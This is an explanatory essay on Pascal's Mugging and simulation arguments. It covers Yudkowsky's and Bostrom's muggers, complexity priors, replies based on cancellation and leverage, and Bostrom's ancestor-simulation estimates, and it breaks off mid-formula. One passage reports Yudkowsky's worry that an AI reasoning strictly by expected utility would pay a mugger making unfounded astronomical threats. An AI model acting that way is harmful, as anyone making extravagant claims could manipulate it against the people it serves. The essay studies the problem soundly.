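# Simulation Arguments and the Claim to Hold Power from Outside the Simulation

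## What it means to say that we may be simulated

In the thought experiment called Pascal's Mugging, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill more people than our universe could hold. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, posed it in 2007 in *Pascal's Mugging*. The name recalls Pascal's Wager, the seventeenth-century argument that any chance of an infinite reward, however small, makes it prudent to believe in God. Hardly anyone would hand over the money, but explaining why is harder than it seems, because the threat draws on the idea, which some philosophers defend on separate grounds, that the world we observe is a computation run by beings outside it.

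This idea is called the simulation hypothesis. A simulator is a being outside a simulated world who runs it and can alter it. Simulators might themselves live in a simulation that others run. The base level is the world, if there is one, that is not itself simulated. A simulation argument gives positive reasons to believe the hypothesis, or at least narrows the possibilities to a few that include it. The best known, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), depends on how many simulations of people like us advanced civilizations would run. The stranger's claim assumes the simulation hypothesis and adds a good deal to it.

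### Dreams, vats and programs

Philosophers imagined deceptive worlds long before there were computers, and their stories differ in whether they allow for someone outside who has power over the deceived. In a lifelong dream, as David Chalmers (2003) points out in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, the dreamer's own mind produces everything they seem to perceive. No one else runs the dream, so no one could carry out a threat from outside it. René Descartes's evil genius, who feeds false appearances to a disembodied mind, is an outside agent, but that story needs only one victim and no computer.

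In the brain-in-a-vat scenario, a scientist keeps a living brain in a laboratory and connects it to a computer simulation, which supplies the signals that eyes and skin would normally supply and takes the brain's responses as input. The film *The Matrix* (1999) tells much the same story, except that people keep their bodies. Its hero, Neo, thinks he lives in a city in 1999, but he is lying in a pod some two centuries later while machines run the city as a program. He can wake up outside the simulation because he has a body there.

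The people whom the stranger threatens have no such body. Chalmers names the two kinds of case in Nautilus' *Can We Prove the World Isn't a Simulation?*, an extract from the book *Reality+*. A biosim, such as Neo, is a biological being outside the simulation and connected to it, while a pure sim is a being whose brain is itself part of the computation. Both live in a simulation by Chalmers's test, since their sensory inputs come from it and their actions affect it. There could be more pure sims than biosims, because every biosim needs a brain, brains are in limited supply, and connecting them may be tricky, whereas a pure simulation needs only a program and a machine to run it. For that reason Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, holds that statistical arguments like Bostrom's tend to support the pure version. Bostrom (2003), in the newspaper article *The Simulation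 Argument*, called the film's picture of machines keeping human brains in tanks to produce power "ridiculous".

Pure sims can have an inner life only if a mind can run on any material that carries out the right processes, including a computer. This thesis, called substrate-independence, is disputed. Chalmers favours a view of this kind, while the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith suspects that felt experience depends on the biology of neurons. If Godfrey-Smith is right, we might still be biosims, but the stranger's program would contain nobody who could suffer, so the threat would be empty.

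Simulations also differ in how much they cover. A global simulation computes a whole universe in detail. A local one computes a person, a city or the Earth, and roughly fills in the rest when people look at it. Its simulators would have had to revise the far side of the moon, for example, once spacecraft could photograph it. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, adds that simulators with a fixed amount of computing power could run far more simulations if they were simplified than if they were complete, so if we are simulated, we should expect to be in a simplified one. This is a problem for the stranger, because a simulation of the Earth that took little computing power would be poor evidence that its owners could run a program with more people in it than our universe has atoms.

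### A possibility and an argument for it

Nobody can prove that they are not a brain in a vat. Philosophers call a hypothesis like this a sceptical scenario. Chalmers defines it, relative to a given belief, as one that we cannot rule out with certainty and that would make us give up the belief if we accepted it. Suppose that yesterday someone secretly connected a traveller to a simulation of a flight to Las Vegas. The traveller now falsely believes that they are in a casino, and nothing in their experience reveals the deception. The scenario threatens any claim to *know* where one is, but it gives no reason to think that such a thing has happened. A person can admit the possibility while giving it a probability of one in a trillion.

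(Chalmers denies that a lifelong simulation is sceptical in this sense, on the ground that its inhabitants' hands and tables would be real things made of bits. That dispute concerns what would be true of us if we were simulated, and leaves open how probable it is that we are.)

On Bostrom's account, a simulation argument, unlike a sceptical one, begins by granting that the world is much as we take it to be, including what our best theories imply about the computing power of a mature civilization. It then argues from those beliefs that we should revise some of them. The argument depends on how common simulated people are. An infinite universe may well contain a few brains in vats, so perhaps nobody should put the chance of being one at exactly zero, but Bostrom sees no ground for serious doubt as long as they are rare compared with brains in skulls. The simulation argument gives a reason to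 think that the proportion of simulated people may be high. It relies on premises about future technology that the sceptic does not need and that evidence could strengthen or weaken.

The resulting probability is less clear. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* cites an earlier estimate by Bostrom of roughly 20%. In the FAQ, Bostrom refers only to a "substantial probability" and declines to give a number, partly because one would suggest more precision than the evidence allows. Bostrom also stresses that one can accept the argument and reject the hypothesis, since the argument leaves two other possibilities open.

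The mugger in the street offers nothing comparable. Taken alone, the mugger's claim is like a sceptical scenario, because nobody can refute it and there is little reason beyond the mugger's word to believe it.

### Credence, place and stakes

A credence is the probability that a person assigns to a claim, from 0 to 1. When two claims are independent, the credence in both together is the product of the two credences. Chalmers uses this rule in answering Godfrey-Smith's doubts. Someone with a credence of 0.1 that conscious humanlike sims are possible, and a credence of 0.1 that unsimulated beings will create many of them, should have a credence of 0.01 that most humanlike beings are simulated. Chalmers considers that enough to take the hypothesis seriously. This calculation assumes the two claims are independent, but a civilization that knew its simulated people would be conscious might decide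 not to make them for that reason.

Going from "most humanlike beings are simulated" to "I am probably simulated" takes a further step. The first claim is about the world as a whole, while the second is a self-locating belief, a belief about who, where or when one is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) introduces the idea with two stories by the philosopher John Perry. In one, Perry follows a trail of sugar round a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack, and finally realizes that he is that shopper. He had believed all along that somebody was making a mess, but not that he was the one making it. In the other, an amnesiac named Rudolf Lingens is lost in the Stanford library. He reads his own biography and a detailed account of the building, but still does not know that he is Lingens or that he is on floor six.

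Suppose the library has ten floors that look alike from within, and Lingens has read that nine of them are below ground. His credence that he is below ground should presumably be 0.9. If he then finds a window with a view of treetops, that credence should fall sharply, because he has learned something that distinguishes the floors. An indifference principle is a rule that a person should spread credence evenly over the observers they might be when nothing distinguishes those observers. Much of the argument over simulation concerns what evidence should count as distinguishing simulated observers from unsimulated ones.

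A credence alone settles no decision, since it also matters how good or bad the outcomes are. Expected utility combines the two. For an act A with possible outcomes o,

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o),

which means: multiply the value U of each outcome by its probability if one does A, and add up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works through the case of a walker who gives rain a probability of 0.6. Carrying an umbrella is worth 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0 in the rain and 10 in the dry. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. Now let the umbrella be worth 4, a soaking 2 and a free, dry walk 8. The walker ranks the outcomes exactly as before, yet leaving the umbrella now scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 against 4, and the advice flips.

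So the size of the gaps between outcomes matters as well as their order, and a mugger who cannot make the story more believable can always make the stakes larger. If each life counts equally, a one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths weighs as much as a thousand certain deaths. But the probabilities in the formula are conditional on the act. If the victims are equally likely to die whether or not the mugger is paid, the deaths count equally against both choices, and the decision depends only on the five dollars.

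### Short programs and very large numbers

Because the stakes can be made arbitrarily large, the story's starting probability matters a great deal. One well-known proposal for setting it is the complexity prior, which puts numbers on Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations. It treats each hypothesis as a computer program, written as a string of 0s and 1s, and gives it the probability of producing that string by tossing a fair coin for each digit. This probability halves with each extra bit, so a 10-bit program starts at 1 in 1,024 and a 20-bit program at 1 in 1,048,576. Evidence then raises or lowers these figures.

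The arithmetic is uncertain because a program's length depends on the language it is written in, and no general method exists for finding the shortest program that yields a given result. Twenty bits is an illustration, and nobody has a bit count for the mugger's story. Yudkowsky notes that the story is longer than it sounds. "Magic powers from outside the Matrix" is only six words in English, but the program would have to specify an outer world able to run enormous computations, our own world inside it, and a way for this particular stranger to communicate with someone in the outer world.

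The size of the threatened population, by contrast, adds very little complexity. The complexity prior depends on the length of a program, not on how long the program runs or how much memory it uses. An instruction to repeat a step a billion times is barely longer than an instruction to repeat it ten times. A few laws and a starting state can likewise produce a universe of galaxies without any further bits. One could add a penalty for large computations, and *Pascal's Mugging* considers this, but the penalty would have the odd effect of favouring the view that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, because a backdrop takes less memory to compute.

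How far the number can outrun the program becomes clear from up-arrow notation, which the computer scientist Donald Knuth devised for writing huge numbers briefly. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation:

3↑3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.

Two arrows repeat the exponentiation:

3↑↑3 = 3↑(3↑3) = 3↑27 = 7,625,597,484,987,

which is already nearly a thousand times the number of people now alive. In general 3↑↑n is a tower of n threes, each the exponent of the one below it, which one works out from the top down. Three arrows repeat the double arrow:

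3↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑(3↑↑3) = 3↑↑7,625,597,484,987.

The number 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of threes more than seven trillion layers high. Towers of one, two and three layers equal 3, 27 and about 7.6 trillion. A tower of four layers is a number with about 3.6 trillion digits, and trillions of layers still remain. By comparison, the number of atoms in the known universe, about 10 to the power of 80, has 81 digits. The mugger's threat uses a larger number with four arrows, 3↑↑↑↑3.

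Under the complexity prior, a hypothesis would need a program of about 12 trillion bits to start with a probability as small as one divided by the four-layer tower. An ordinary novel fits into a few million bits. So however elaborate the mugger's story is, its complexity seems unlikely to shrink the probability as fast as a few arrows can increase the number of victims.

### What the mugger has to be right about

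The threat is real only if several claims are all true. The credence in all of them together is the credence in the first, multiplied by the credence in each later claim given the ones before it.

Simulation arguments bear directly on whether we are simulated, which is one factor in the probability of the mugger's claim. For someone who starts with a credence of 0.2 that we are simulated, even a proof that we are would make the whole claim at most five times as probable, if it taught them nothing else.

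Bostrom expects simulators to be natural beings, subject to the laws of their own level and quite possibly finite. They could have enough resources to run our world but nowhere near enough to simulate 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

Simulators could exist without having any connection to a man in the street who claims to hold their power and asks for five dollars. Bostrom would attribute most reports of glitches in the world to hallucination, faulty memory or fraud even if we are in a simulation, and a mugger has an obvious motive for fraud.

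Bostrom's advice to people who may be simulated is, to a first approximation, to do what they would do anyway, which includes getting enough sleep and being kind to other people and animals. Before adopting that advice, someone who decides by expected utility would need a reason to think that the probability of the mugger's claim, or the difference that paying would make to that probability, is small enough to offset the number of lives at stake.

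## The stranger who claims powers from outside the Matrix

In *Pascal's Mugging*, the mugger threatens to simulate 3↑↑↑↑3 people on a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, and kill them if nobody pays him. He could do this only if our world were a computation, the world outside had room for computations of any finite size, and he were in contact with a simulator.

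Yudkowsky grants that these requirements make the story far less probable than it sounds, but denies that this solves the problem. His example is a probability written as a decimal point, followed by as many zeros as the Bible has letters (a few million), and then a 1. Multiplying a tower of four threes by that fraction would remove a few million of its roughly 3.6 trillion digits, or about one in a million. The mugger's number is a vastly taller tower, so the same multiplication leaves it practically unchanged.

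Suppose, for illustration, that the whole story, including the number 3↑↑3, takes 1,000 bits, and that each further arrow adds ten bits. A 1,000-bit story has a prior probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹. With 3↑↑3 victims, about 7.6 trillion, the expected number of deaths is below 10⁻²⁸⁸, which is negligible. A third arrow divides the probability by 1,024 but raises the number of victims to 3↑↑↑3, which makes the threat overwhelming. The same change would happen at the third arrow even if the story were a thousand times as long.

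Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) explains that the same problem arises without a mugger. A person who follows the complexity prior has to calculate the expected utility of any act by adding up probability times value over every hypothesis, including those in which the act affects vast numbers of unseen people. The values can grow faster than the probabilities shrink, in which case later terms are larger than earlier ones and the sum never converges. Sums used only to predict an observation do converge, because no hypothesis can contribute more than its probability. A commenter on the 2007 post had already remarked that people can mug themselves by wondering whether their next act decides the fate of 3↑↑↑↑3 others.

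In 2007, Yudkowsky worried that while people laugh at the mugger and walk on, an artificial intelligence that reasoned strictly by the complexity prior would have no instinct to do so. He wrote that he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than pay, but he could not satisfactorily explain what was wrong with the calculation, and he put the problem to his readers.

### Four factors

The mugger's claim is a conjunction, and it helps to see which part of it carries the weight. Let N be the number of people under threat. The expected number of lives that a payment saves is

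N × P(S) × P(R given S) × P(M given S and R) × D.

Here S is the claim that we are simulated, R the claim that the outside world can run N people, and M the claim that this mugger speaks for a simulator. Assuming all three are true, D is the probability that the N people die if the mugger isn't paid, minus the probability that they die if he is. D is close to 1 if the simulator will do exactly as the mugger says. It is zero if the mugger is bluffing or if the people will die whatever happens, and negative if payment makes their deaths more likely.

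Nobody has good figures for any of these, so these values are again illustrations. Let P(S) be one in a million, P(R given S) one in a thousand and D one in a thousand. Let P(M given S and R) be 10⁻⁶⁰, which is about what the complexity prior would give if describing the mugger's link to the outside took 200 extra bits. The product of the four factors is 10⁻⁷².

The value of N depends on what the outside world is like. Our own universe does not contain enough atoms to make 3↑↑↑↑3 people, so a man who claimed to hold that many hostages in it would be easy to dismiss. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that the same objection defeats the mugger if the physics we observe also governs the outside world, because that many people would not fit into any region a signal could ever reach. The commenter added that this is not a very reasonable assumption about a world nobody has seen. Another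 commenter suggested that a mugger bound by such limits could still threaten on the order of 10⁵⁰ people.

The table gives the expected number of deaths that a payment would prevent if the chance that we are simulated is one in a million, and if it is one in three. A person might arrive at one in three by treating the three possibilities in Bostrom's 2003 argument as equally likely.

| Credence that we are simulated | N = 10⁵⁰ | N = 3↑↑↑↑3 |
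|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10⁻²² | practically 3↑↑↑↑3 |
| 1 in 3 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | practically 3↑↑↑↑3 |

Raising the first factor multiplies the result by about 333,000, or some 18 bits, but the smaller threat is still negligible in both rows and the larger one still overwhelming. The change could tip the decision, by raising expected deaths from below one to above one, only if N times the other three factors lay between 3 and 1,000,000, which is a fairly narrow range.

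With a threat of 10⁵⁰ deaths, someone who put the probability of the mugger's link to a simulator at 10⁻³⁰ instead of 10⁻⁶⁰ would face 100 million expected deaths even in the first row. Arguing over bits still matters at that size, because a sufficiently elaborate story would bring the figure down again. It no longer matters when the threat is 3↑↑↑↑3 deaths. The simulation hypothesis therefore helps the mugger mainly by allowing for a number that large, since it provides a place where our physics need not apply. Raising the probability that we are simulated adds very little to that.

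It might even weaken the stranger's claim. Suppose we learned that we live in a simulation that uses little computing power, and that its simulators have physics like our own. The first factor would rise to 1, and the second would fall to nearly nothing for any N much above 10⁵⁰. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay on the website of the writer Gwern, makes a related point. Someone who has merely heard of the simulation argument has no reason to think that the outside world is any particular size, and so should not go looking for a way out to greater riches. Real evidence, such as stars flashing on and off in formation, would be different. The essay concludes that we cannot sensibly assign a probability to the size of the outside world. But declining to give a probability does not show that it is zero, and the complexity prior does give one, because an outside world with unlimited room can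 have a short program.

### Whether the opposite outcome cancels the threat

Many people's first reply to the mugger concerns D. He might kill the people after taking the money, or spare them after a refusal, so they ask why refusing should make the deaths more likely. One commenter on the post compared the threat with typing the letters QWERTYUIOP. Typing them might set off near-infinite suffering in the world outside, through some quirk in what the simulators have programmed, but it might just as easily prevent such suffering. Nobody avoids typing them for that reason, because nothing connects them with one result more than the other.

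Yudkowsky asked why the two possibilities should be *exactly* equally probable. They are different scenarios with different programs, and someone who calculated their probabilities without wanting them to match would have no reason to expect agreement to the last digit. Suppose the probabilities differ by only 2 to the power of minus a googolplex, where a googolplex is 1 followed by a googol of zeros and a googol is 10¹⁰⁰. A tower of only six threes is already larger than 2 to the power of a googolplex. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by the difference therefore still gives practically 3↑↑↑↑3, so the decision depends on which possibility is slightly more probable.

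Another commenter replied that the reversed hypothesis is as complex as the original and has the same evidence behind it. That may be true in some programming languages, where "kill if unpaid" and "kill if paid" differ by a single symbol. In a language where one of them takes an extra bit, its probability is half that of the other. This kind of reply works better against the original Pascal's Wager, where for every god who rewards believers one can imagine a god who rewards only atheists. Since both rewards are infinite, it is easy to argue that they cancel. With finite rewards, a small difference in probability makes one expected reward larger than the other.

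Even if every threat had an exact opposite, the stakes would not necessarily cancel overall. If a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on are the probability-weighted stakes of ever larger threats, adding them in pairs, (a₁ − a₁) + (a₂ − a₂) + ..., gives zero. But the same terms in the order a₁ + a₂ − a₁ + a₃ − a₂ + ... give running totals that grow without limit if the stakes do. As a commenter noted, the possible outcomes of an act have no natural order, so there is no obvious reason to choose the one that gives zero.

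The fullest defence of cancellation is *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (2023), by the philosophers Hiller and Hasan. In their dialogue, a mugger offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for his wallet. A passer-by asks what would happen if Pascal refused and the next person in the alley gave him the same reward for refusing. The mugger calls this outlandish, but it is hardly more so than his own offer. Hiller and Hasan think his trick is to count the remote possibilities on one side of the choice and ignore those on the other. They argue that for each strange outcome that might follow from paying, there is one of equal probability and value that might follow from refusing. For example, the wallet might grow wings and land in the mugger's sink if Pascal hands it over, but it is just as likely to land in Pascal's own sink if he keeps it.

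They claim only that Pascal, from where he stands, has no reason to give either collection of outcomes the greater expected value, not that the two are objectively equal. They allow that if he had such a reason, perhaps he should pay. This claim is weaker than the defence needs. Having no reason to think that one side has greater expected value is different from having a reason to think that the sides are exactly equal, and with stakes this large, any imbalance in favour of paying would mean that Pascal should hand over his wallet. The mugger has also spoken up for one side, so the defence works only if his words carry no weight as evidence.

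### What the mugger's words are worth

A statement is evidence for a claim if people are more likely to make it when the claim is true than when it is false. The mugger's words would provide no evidence only if the two probabilities were exactly equal, which seems as unlikely as exact cancellation. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post observed that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Others answered that this need not be true of a being from outside the world, and that if the mugger is an ordinary man, he has begun with an outrageous lie for profit.

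Hiller and Hasan go further and argue that the demand is evidence against the powers. A being who could hand out quadrillions of days of bliss would hardly bother to demand a wallet, but a fraud would. Suppose that one ordinary person in a million would try this story in an alley, and one powerful being in a billion. Pascal should then think the powers about a thousand times less probable than he did before hearing the story.

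This seems right, and it refutes the idea that the mugger deserves some credit just for speaking. The threat remains, however, because a factor of a thousand matters no more beside 3↑↑↑↑3 than the factor of 333,000 did. The objection works only if D is zero or negative. Powerful beings may seldom beg, but those who do beg and threaten might carry out the threat slightly more often when they aren't paid. Hiller and Hasan answer that this is no more likely than that someone who keeps his wallet will be given bliss. If it is less likely, Pascal should certainly refuse. But he would then be relying on a guess about the habits of beings who have never spoken to him, and he has no better evidence for that guess than for the one the mugger invites him to make.

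*A Thought on Pascal's Mugging*, a post from 2010, traces the problem to a confusion between talk of enormous harm and enormous harm itself. It argues that a mugger who only mentions a number has not given nearly enough evidence to make a hypothesis about that many units of harm worth attention. The same is true of nearly every mention of "3↑↑↑↑3". But the complexity prior assigns the hypothesis a probability before anyone speaks, and even a probability as small as 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ is far more than the mugger needs.

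Other readers wanted threats to become less credible as they grow larger. One said that if someone demanded $5,000, a threat to kill one person would worry him, and a threat to kill ten would worry him very slightly less. A threat to kill a thousand would worry him roughly ten times less, and he would ignore a threat to kill a million. This is a sensible rule about criminals, since few of them could kill a million people, but Yudkowsky replied that it does not apply to the world in general. The first nuclear physicists had to calculate whether an atomic bomb could set fire to the atmosphere, and they could not dismiss the possibility as improbable merely because it would have killed everybody. Yudkowsky was willing to consider probabilities as small as one divided by 3↑↑↑↑3, but the complexity prior does not assign them to stories as short as the mugger's. In the same discussion, the economist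 Robin Hanson proposed a different reason for such a small probability: hardly anyone can be in a position to decide the fate of so many others. Yudkowsky later called this the leverage penalty.

The mugger might also have made the number up. One commenter argued that once a threat is too large for the victim to check, the figure stops mattering, and the victim faces either overwhelming force or a bluff. Another calculated how sure the victim would have to be that it was a bluff. If the victim assigns a probability of only 1/√N to a threat to N people being genuine, the expected number of deaths is N × 1/√N = √N. For N = 3↑↑↑3, which is smaller than the number in the original threat, the square root is still far larger than the number of anything in our universe.

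A real simulator could presumably prove his powers at once by rearranging the stars, and would have little reason to ask for small sums of money. The mugger's failure to give any such proof is good evidence against him, though it could be explained. One commenter suggested that the most plausible real mugging would be a test of whether simulated people calculate expected utility coherently, with the simulation shut down if they fail. That makes the story even less likely, but like the missing demonstration, it changes only the third factor, and by a modest amount. A person who refuses for lack of proof should also be able to say what would count as proof, which becomes difficult in Yudkowsky's later story of a mugger who does open the sky.

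Finally, anyone with a reputation for paying will attract more muggers. One commenter noted that such a person could be manipulated by anybody willing to make unfounded claims with big enough numbers. This is an excellent practical reason not to pay, but it barely affects the calculation, because losing everything one owns is a small finite loss compared with 3↑↑↑↑3 lives, even when those lives are weighted by any probability the complexity prior allows. The harm from paying would matter only if it were on the same scale as the mugger's threat. Another commenter suggested that it could be, since somebody who gave in to every false threat might be unable to respond to a genuine threat of 3↑↑↑↑3 deaths.

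A policy might also influence the simulators. If they threaten only people who can be expected to pay, resolving in advance never to give in protects the hostages. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, another post from 2010, holds that the problem disappears if one resolves to ignore all blackmail and accept only trades that leave both sides better off. This works only if the simulator knows of the resolution and has no other motive for killing. The same post points out that it also doesn't help against a mugger who makes a promise instead of a threat.

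### Bostrom's mugger from the Seventh Dimension

Bostrom wrote such a version in 2009, a three-page dialogue in the journal *Analysis* that is also called *Pascal's Mugging*. A mugger stops Pascal in a dark alley but has forgotten his gun. He offers instead to take the wallet now and bring back double its contents tomorrow, then raises the offer to ten times. Pascal thinks there may be one chance in a thousand that the mugger would keep his word, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents. The wallet holds 10 livres, and Pascal objects that the mugger is much less likely to return 20,000 than 100, because he probably does not have that much.

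The mugger now claims magical powers. He is an "Operator of the Seventh Dimension", he explains, as his pale face, dark eyes and black clothes should indicate. Pascal puts the probability that he has the powers at one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵). Asked for the probability that he has them *and* will deliver on any promise, however extravagant, Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The 10 livres are worth one happy day to him, and he values every further happy day as much as the first. A promise of 10 quadrillion days would therefore be a fair exchange. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, and the expected gain is

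10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 happy days,

or "nearly 100 Utils" in the mugger's words. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

Nobody in the dialogue suggests that Pascal lives in a simulation, so the first of the four factors is absent, but the problem remains. The mugger's Seventh Dimension plays the same role as the outside world in Yudkowsky's version, because nobody in the alley knows its limits. Bostrom also removes two distractions. The mugger insists that his powers are finite, so Pascal cannot blame a paradox of infinity, and he offers a reward, so Pascal cannot refuse on the ground that one should never give in to threats.

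In *Pascal's Muggle* Yudkowsky complained that 1,000 quadrillion days is much too small a number to make his point. He would readily assign a probability below 10⁻¹⁸ to a random person being what he calls a "Matrix Lord". At a probability of 10⁻²⁰, the promised days are worth a hundredth of a day in expectation, and Pascal should refuse the offer. Even an offer to save a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives would present no difficulty. A story that takes more than 332 bits to specify has a prior probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and a full description of the mugger, his motives and the laws of his home world could well take more than that. The difficulty begins with numbers built by exponentiating twice, such as a googolplex. To offset a googolplex of lives, the story would have to be about a googol bits long, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

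Bostrom's mugger can avoid the complaint because he asks for Pascal's credence before naming the reward. If Pascal said 10⁻²⁰, the mugger would promise 10²² days. The two versions expose different mistakes. Bostrom's Pascal commits himself to one fixed probability for every promise, so a mugger can exploit him with a large enough promise, however small that probability is. Yudkowsky's reader can lower the probability as the story grows more complicated, but it may still fall too slowly to offset the growing reward.

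The obvious remedy is for Bostrom's Pascal to hear the promise before he estimates the chance that the mugger will keep it. The philosopher Peter Baumann objected in the same issue of *Analysis* that the probability should depend on the size of the promise. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* replies that every reward would come from magic, so once Pascal has allowed for the magic, a larger promise need not be much harder to keep than a smaller one. A commenter there gave a counterexample in which the mugger hears that the chance of his keeping an arbitrary promise is one in 10³⁰, then promises an easy card trick. Pascal would surely raise his estimate, perhaps to 0.8, so it seems that he should also be free to lower it on hearing an astronomical number. The author answered that the trick is probable because it needs no magic. Neither side shows how steeply the estimate should fall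 as the promise grows when magic is required.

Hiller and Hasan let Pascal try this remedy with an actual formula. For a promise of x days of bliss, he gives the mugger a probability of

1 / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000)).

However large x is, x times this probability stays below one millionth of a day, far less than the wallet is worth. The mugger then introduces his Boss, who guarantees that whenever the mugger promises x days, another 2ˣ of his colleagues will silently promise the same. Pascal's expected gain now grows without limit as x grows, even if he divides it by 1,000 quadrillion because the story about the colleagues seems crazy. He can make the gain small again by putting 2ˣ into the denominator of his formula, but he has to admit that his only reason for choosing the new formula is that it lets him keep his wallet.

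Pascal might also distrust his own estimate, because people are bad at judging tiny probabilities, and the difference between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹⁹ turns a good deal into a bad one. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, by the philosopher Russell (2022), examines how far this helps. In its simplest model, there are two equally common kinds of mugger, one with a 10⁻¹⁶ probability of being honest and the other with 10⁻²⁰, and Pascal cannot tell them apart. Whatever he guesses, the average probability that the mugger is honest is therefore about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Each mugger promises enough to give Pascal a fifty per cent expected profit if his guess is right. When he guesses 10⁻¹⁶, the promise is 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days, which is worth only 0.75 of a day on average, so he should plan to refuse. When he guesses 10⁻²⁰, the promise is 1.5 × 10²⁰ days, which is worth over 7,500 days. He should therefore plan to pay only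 the muggers who seem especially shady.

A more realistic model, in which Pascal has some skill but tends to be wrong by a few orders of magnitude, gives a similar result. He should divide an estimate of 10⁻¹² by 225, which protects him from a mugger who offers a hundredfold return but not from one who offers a thousandfold. The correction is always finite, so a large enough offer can overcome it.

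The expected-utility argument for paying also holds even though Pascal would almost certainly never see a reward. A commenter on the 2010 post imagined someone who owned all the money in the world and repeatedly paid ten dollars for a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of winning. That person would have about a 94% chance of running out of money before winning once. Each payment still has positive expected utility if the prize is large enough, because the rare win outweighs all the losses in the average.

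### Capping the stakes or ignoring the odds

Two further proposals leave the mugger's probability alone and change the rule for acting on it. The first puts an upper limit on utility, so that beyond some point extra lives or happy days add almost nothing. A mugger whose story is improbable enough then can't offer anything that outweighs five dollars. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes the drawbacks. An immortal being that had reached its limit would find every possible act equally worthless, and might stop moving and starve. It could still be mugged if its limit were too high, and would give up while it could still do good if the limit were too low. For a person who cares about others, the problem is moral, since beyond some number further deaths would hardly matter. When a commenter on Yudkowsky's post remarked that killing 3↑↑↑↑↑3 puppies does not feel much worse than killing 3↑↑↑↑3,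 Yudkowsky took it as a prime example of insensitivity to scale.

The second proposal is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes a game that exploits this. Someone who ignores all chances of 1 in 20 or less should agree to roll a twenty-sided die, winning a penny on any result from 1 to 19 and losing a fortune on a 20. They would keep playing because their rule implies they cannot lose, and would soon be ruined. The same game works against a lower threshold if the die has more sides. Hiller and Hasan think Pascal should keep his wallet, but they also reject ignoring small probabilities in general, because any large risk can be divided into small ones. If a mugger may be about to knock Pascal out, the chance that he does so in any given quadrillionth of a second is tiny, and if Pascal ignored each of those chances, he would have no reason to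 step back. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, prefers to keep the usual rule and be extremely confident from the start that the mugger is lying or mistaken. The post treats it as obvious that refusing to pay is not irrational, and concedes that the rule could recommend some long-shot gambles even if credences shrink as the stakes grow.

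## Bostrom's ancestor simulations

A credence of one in three that we are simulated does little to support the mugger's claim, but the argument behind that figure is the best-known reason for thinking that simulators might exist at all. In 2003 Bostrom suggested that a civilization far more advanced than ours might use its computers to run ancestor simulations, which reproduce the whole mental history of people like its forebears. If many civilizations each ran many of these simulations, most people with experiences like ours would be simulated. Anyone who expects our descendants to run them therefore has to explain why we should be among the exceptions.

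### The cost of a human history

Bostrom assumes a modest form of substrate-independence, in which a computer would have experiences if it reproduced the workings of a human brain down to about the level of single synapses. Simulating a mind would then take roughly as much computing power as simulating a brain. One estimate scales up from a computer simulation of the retinal tissue that sharpens contrast, and gives about 10¹⁴ operations per second for the whole brain. Another, based on the number of synapses and how often they fire, gives 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷.

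About 100 billion people have lived so far. Allowing each of them 50 years, and 30 million seconds to the year, the total is

10¹¹ people × 50 years × 3 × 10⁷ seconds × 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

Bostrom puts this at 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations for all human mental history. (The product is really about ten times larger, but Bostrom allows for errors of several orders of magnitude.)

Simulating the surroundings would take much less computing power than simulating the brains, because human senses take in at most about 10⁸ bits per second. The simulation could also be local, with microscopic detail supplied only when somebody looked through a microscope. But it might have to model the computers inside it down to individual logic gates, because people can check their results. If somebody noticed a mistake, the simulators could edit that person's memory, or go back a few seconds and run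 the simulation again.

To estimate the available computing power, Bostrom cites a design by the engineer Eric Drexler for a computer the size of a sugar cube that would perform 10²¹ operations per second, and an estimate of 10⁴² for a computer with the mass of a large planet. Both rely only on mechanisms engineers already understand. At 10⁴² operations per second, simulating a human history would take a millionth of a second, even at the higher estimate of 10³⁶ operations. A planet-sized computer using one millionth of its power could run one complete history every second, or some 30 million a year, and an advanced civilization could build many such computers.

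These figures cover only running a simulation. Bostrom does not estimate the work needed to specify the starting state and write software that can identify which details people would notice.

### The formula and the options it leaves

To turn computing power into a fraction of people, Bostrom uses these quantities:

- f_P is the fraction of civilizations at our level that survive to a "posthuman" stage, at which they have most of the technologies that we can already show to be physically possible.
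- f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilizations that want to run ancestor simulations, or that contain individuals with the wish and the means to run a significant number.
- N_I is the average number of ancestor simulations that these interested civilizations run.
- H is the average number of people who live in a civilization before it becomes posthuman.
- f_sim is the fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations.

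For every civilization at our level there is one unsimulated history, with H people in it. There are also, on average, f_P × f_I × N_I simulated histories, which Bostrom takes to have H people each. So

f_sim = (f_P f_I N_I H) / (f_P f_I N_I H + H),

and since H appears in every term, it cancels:

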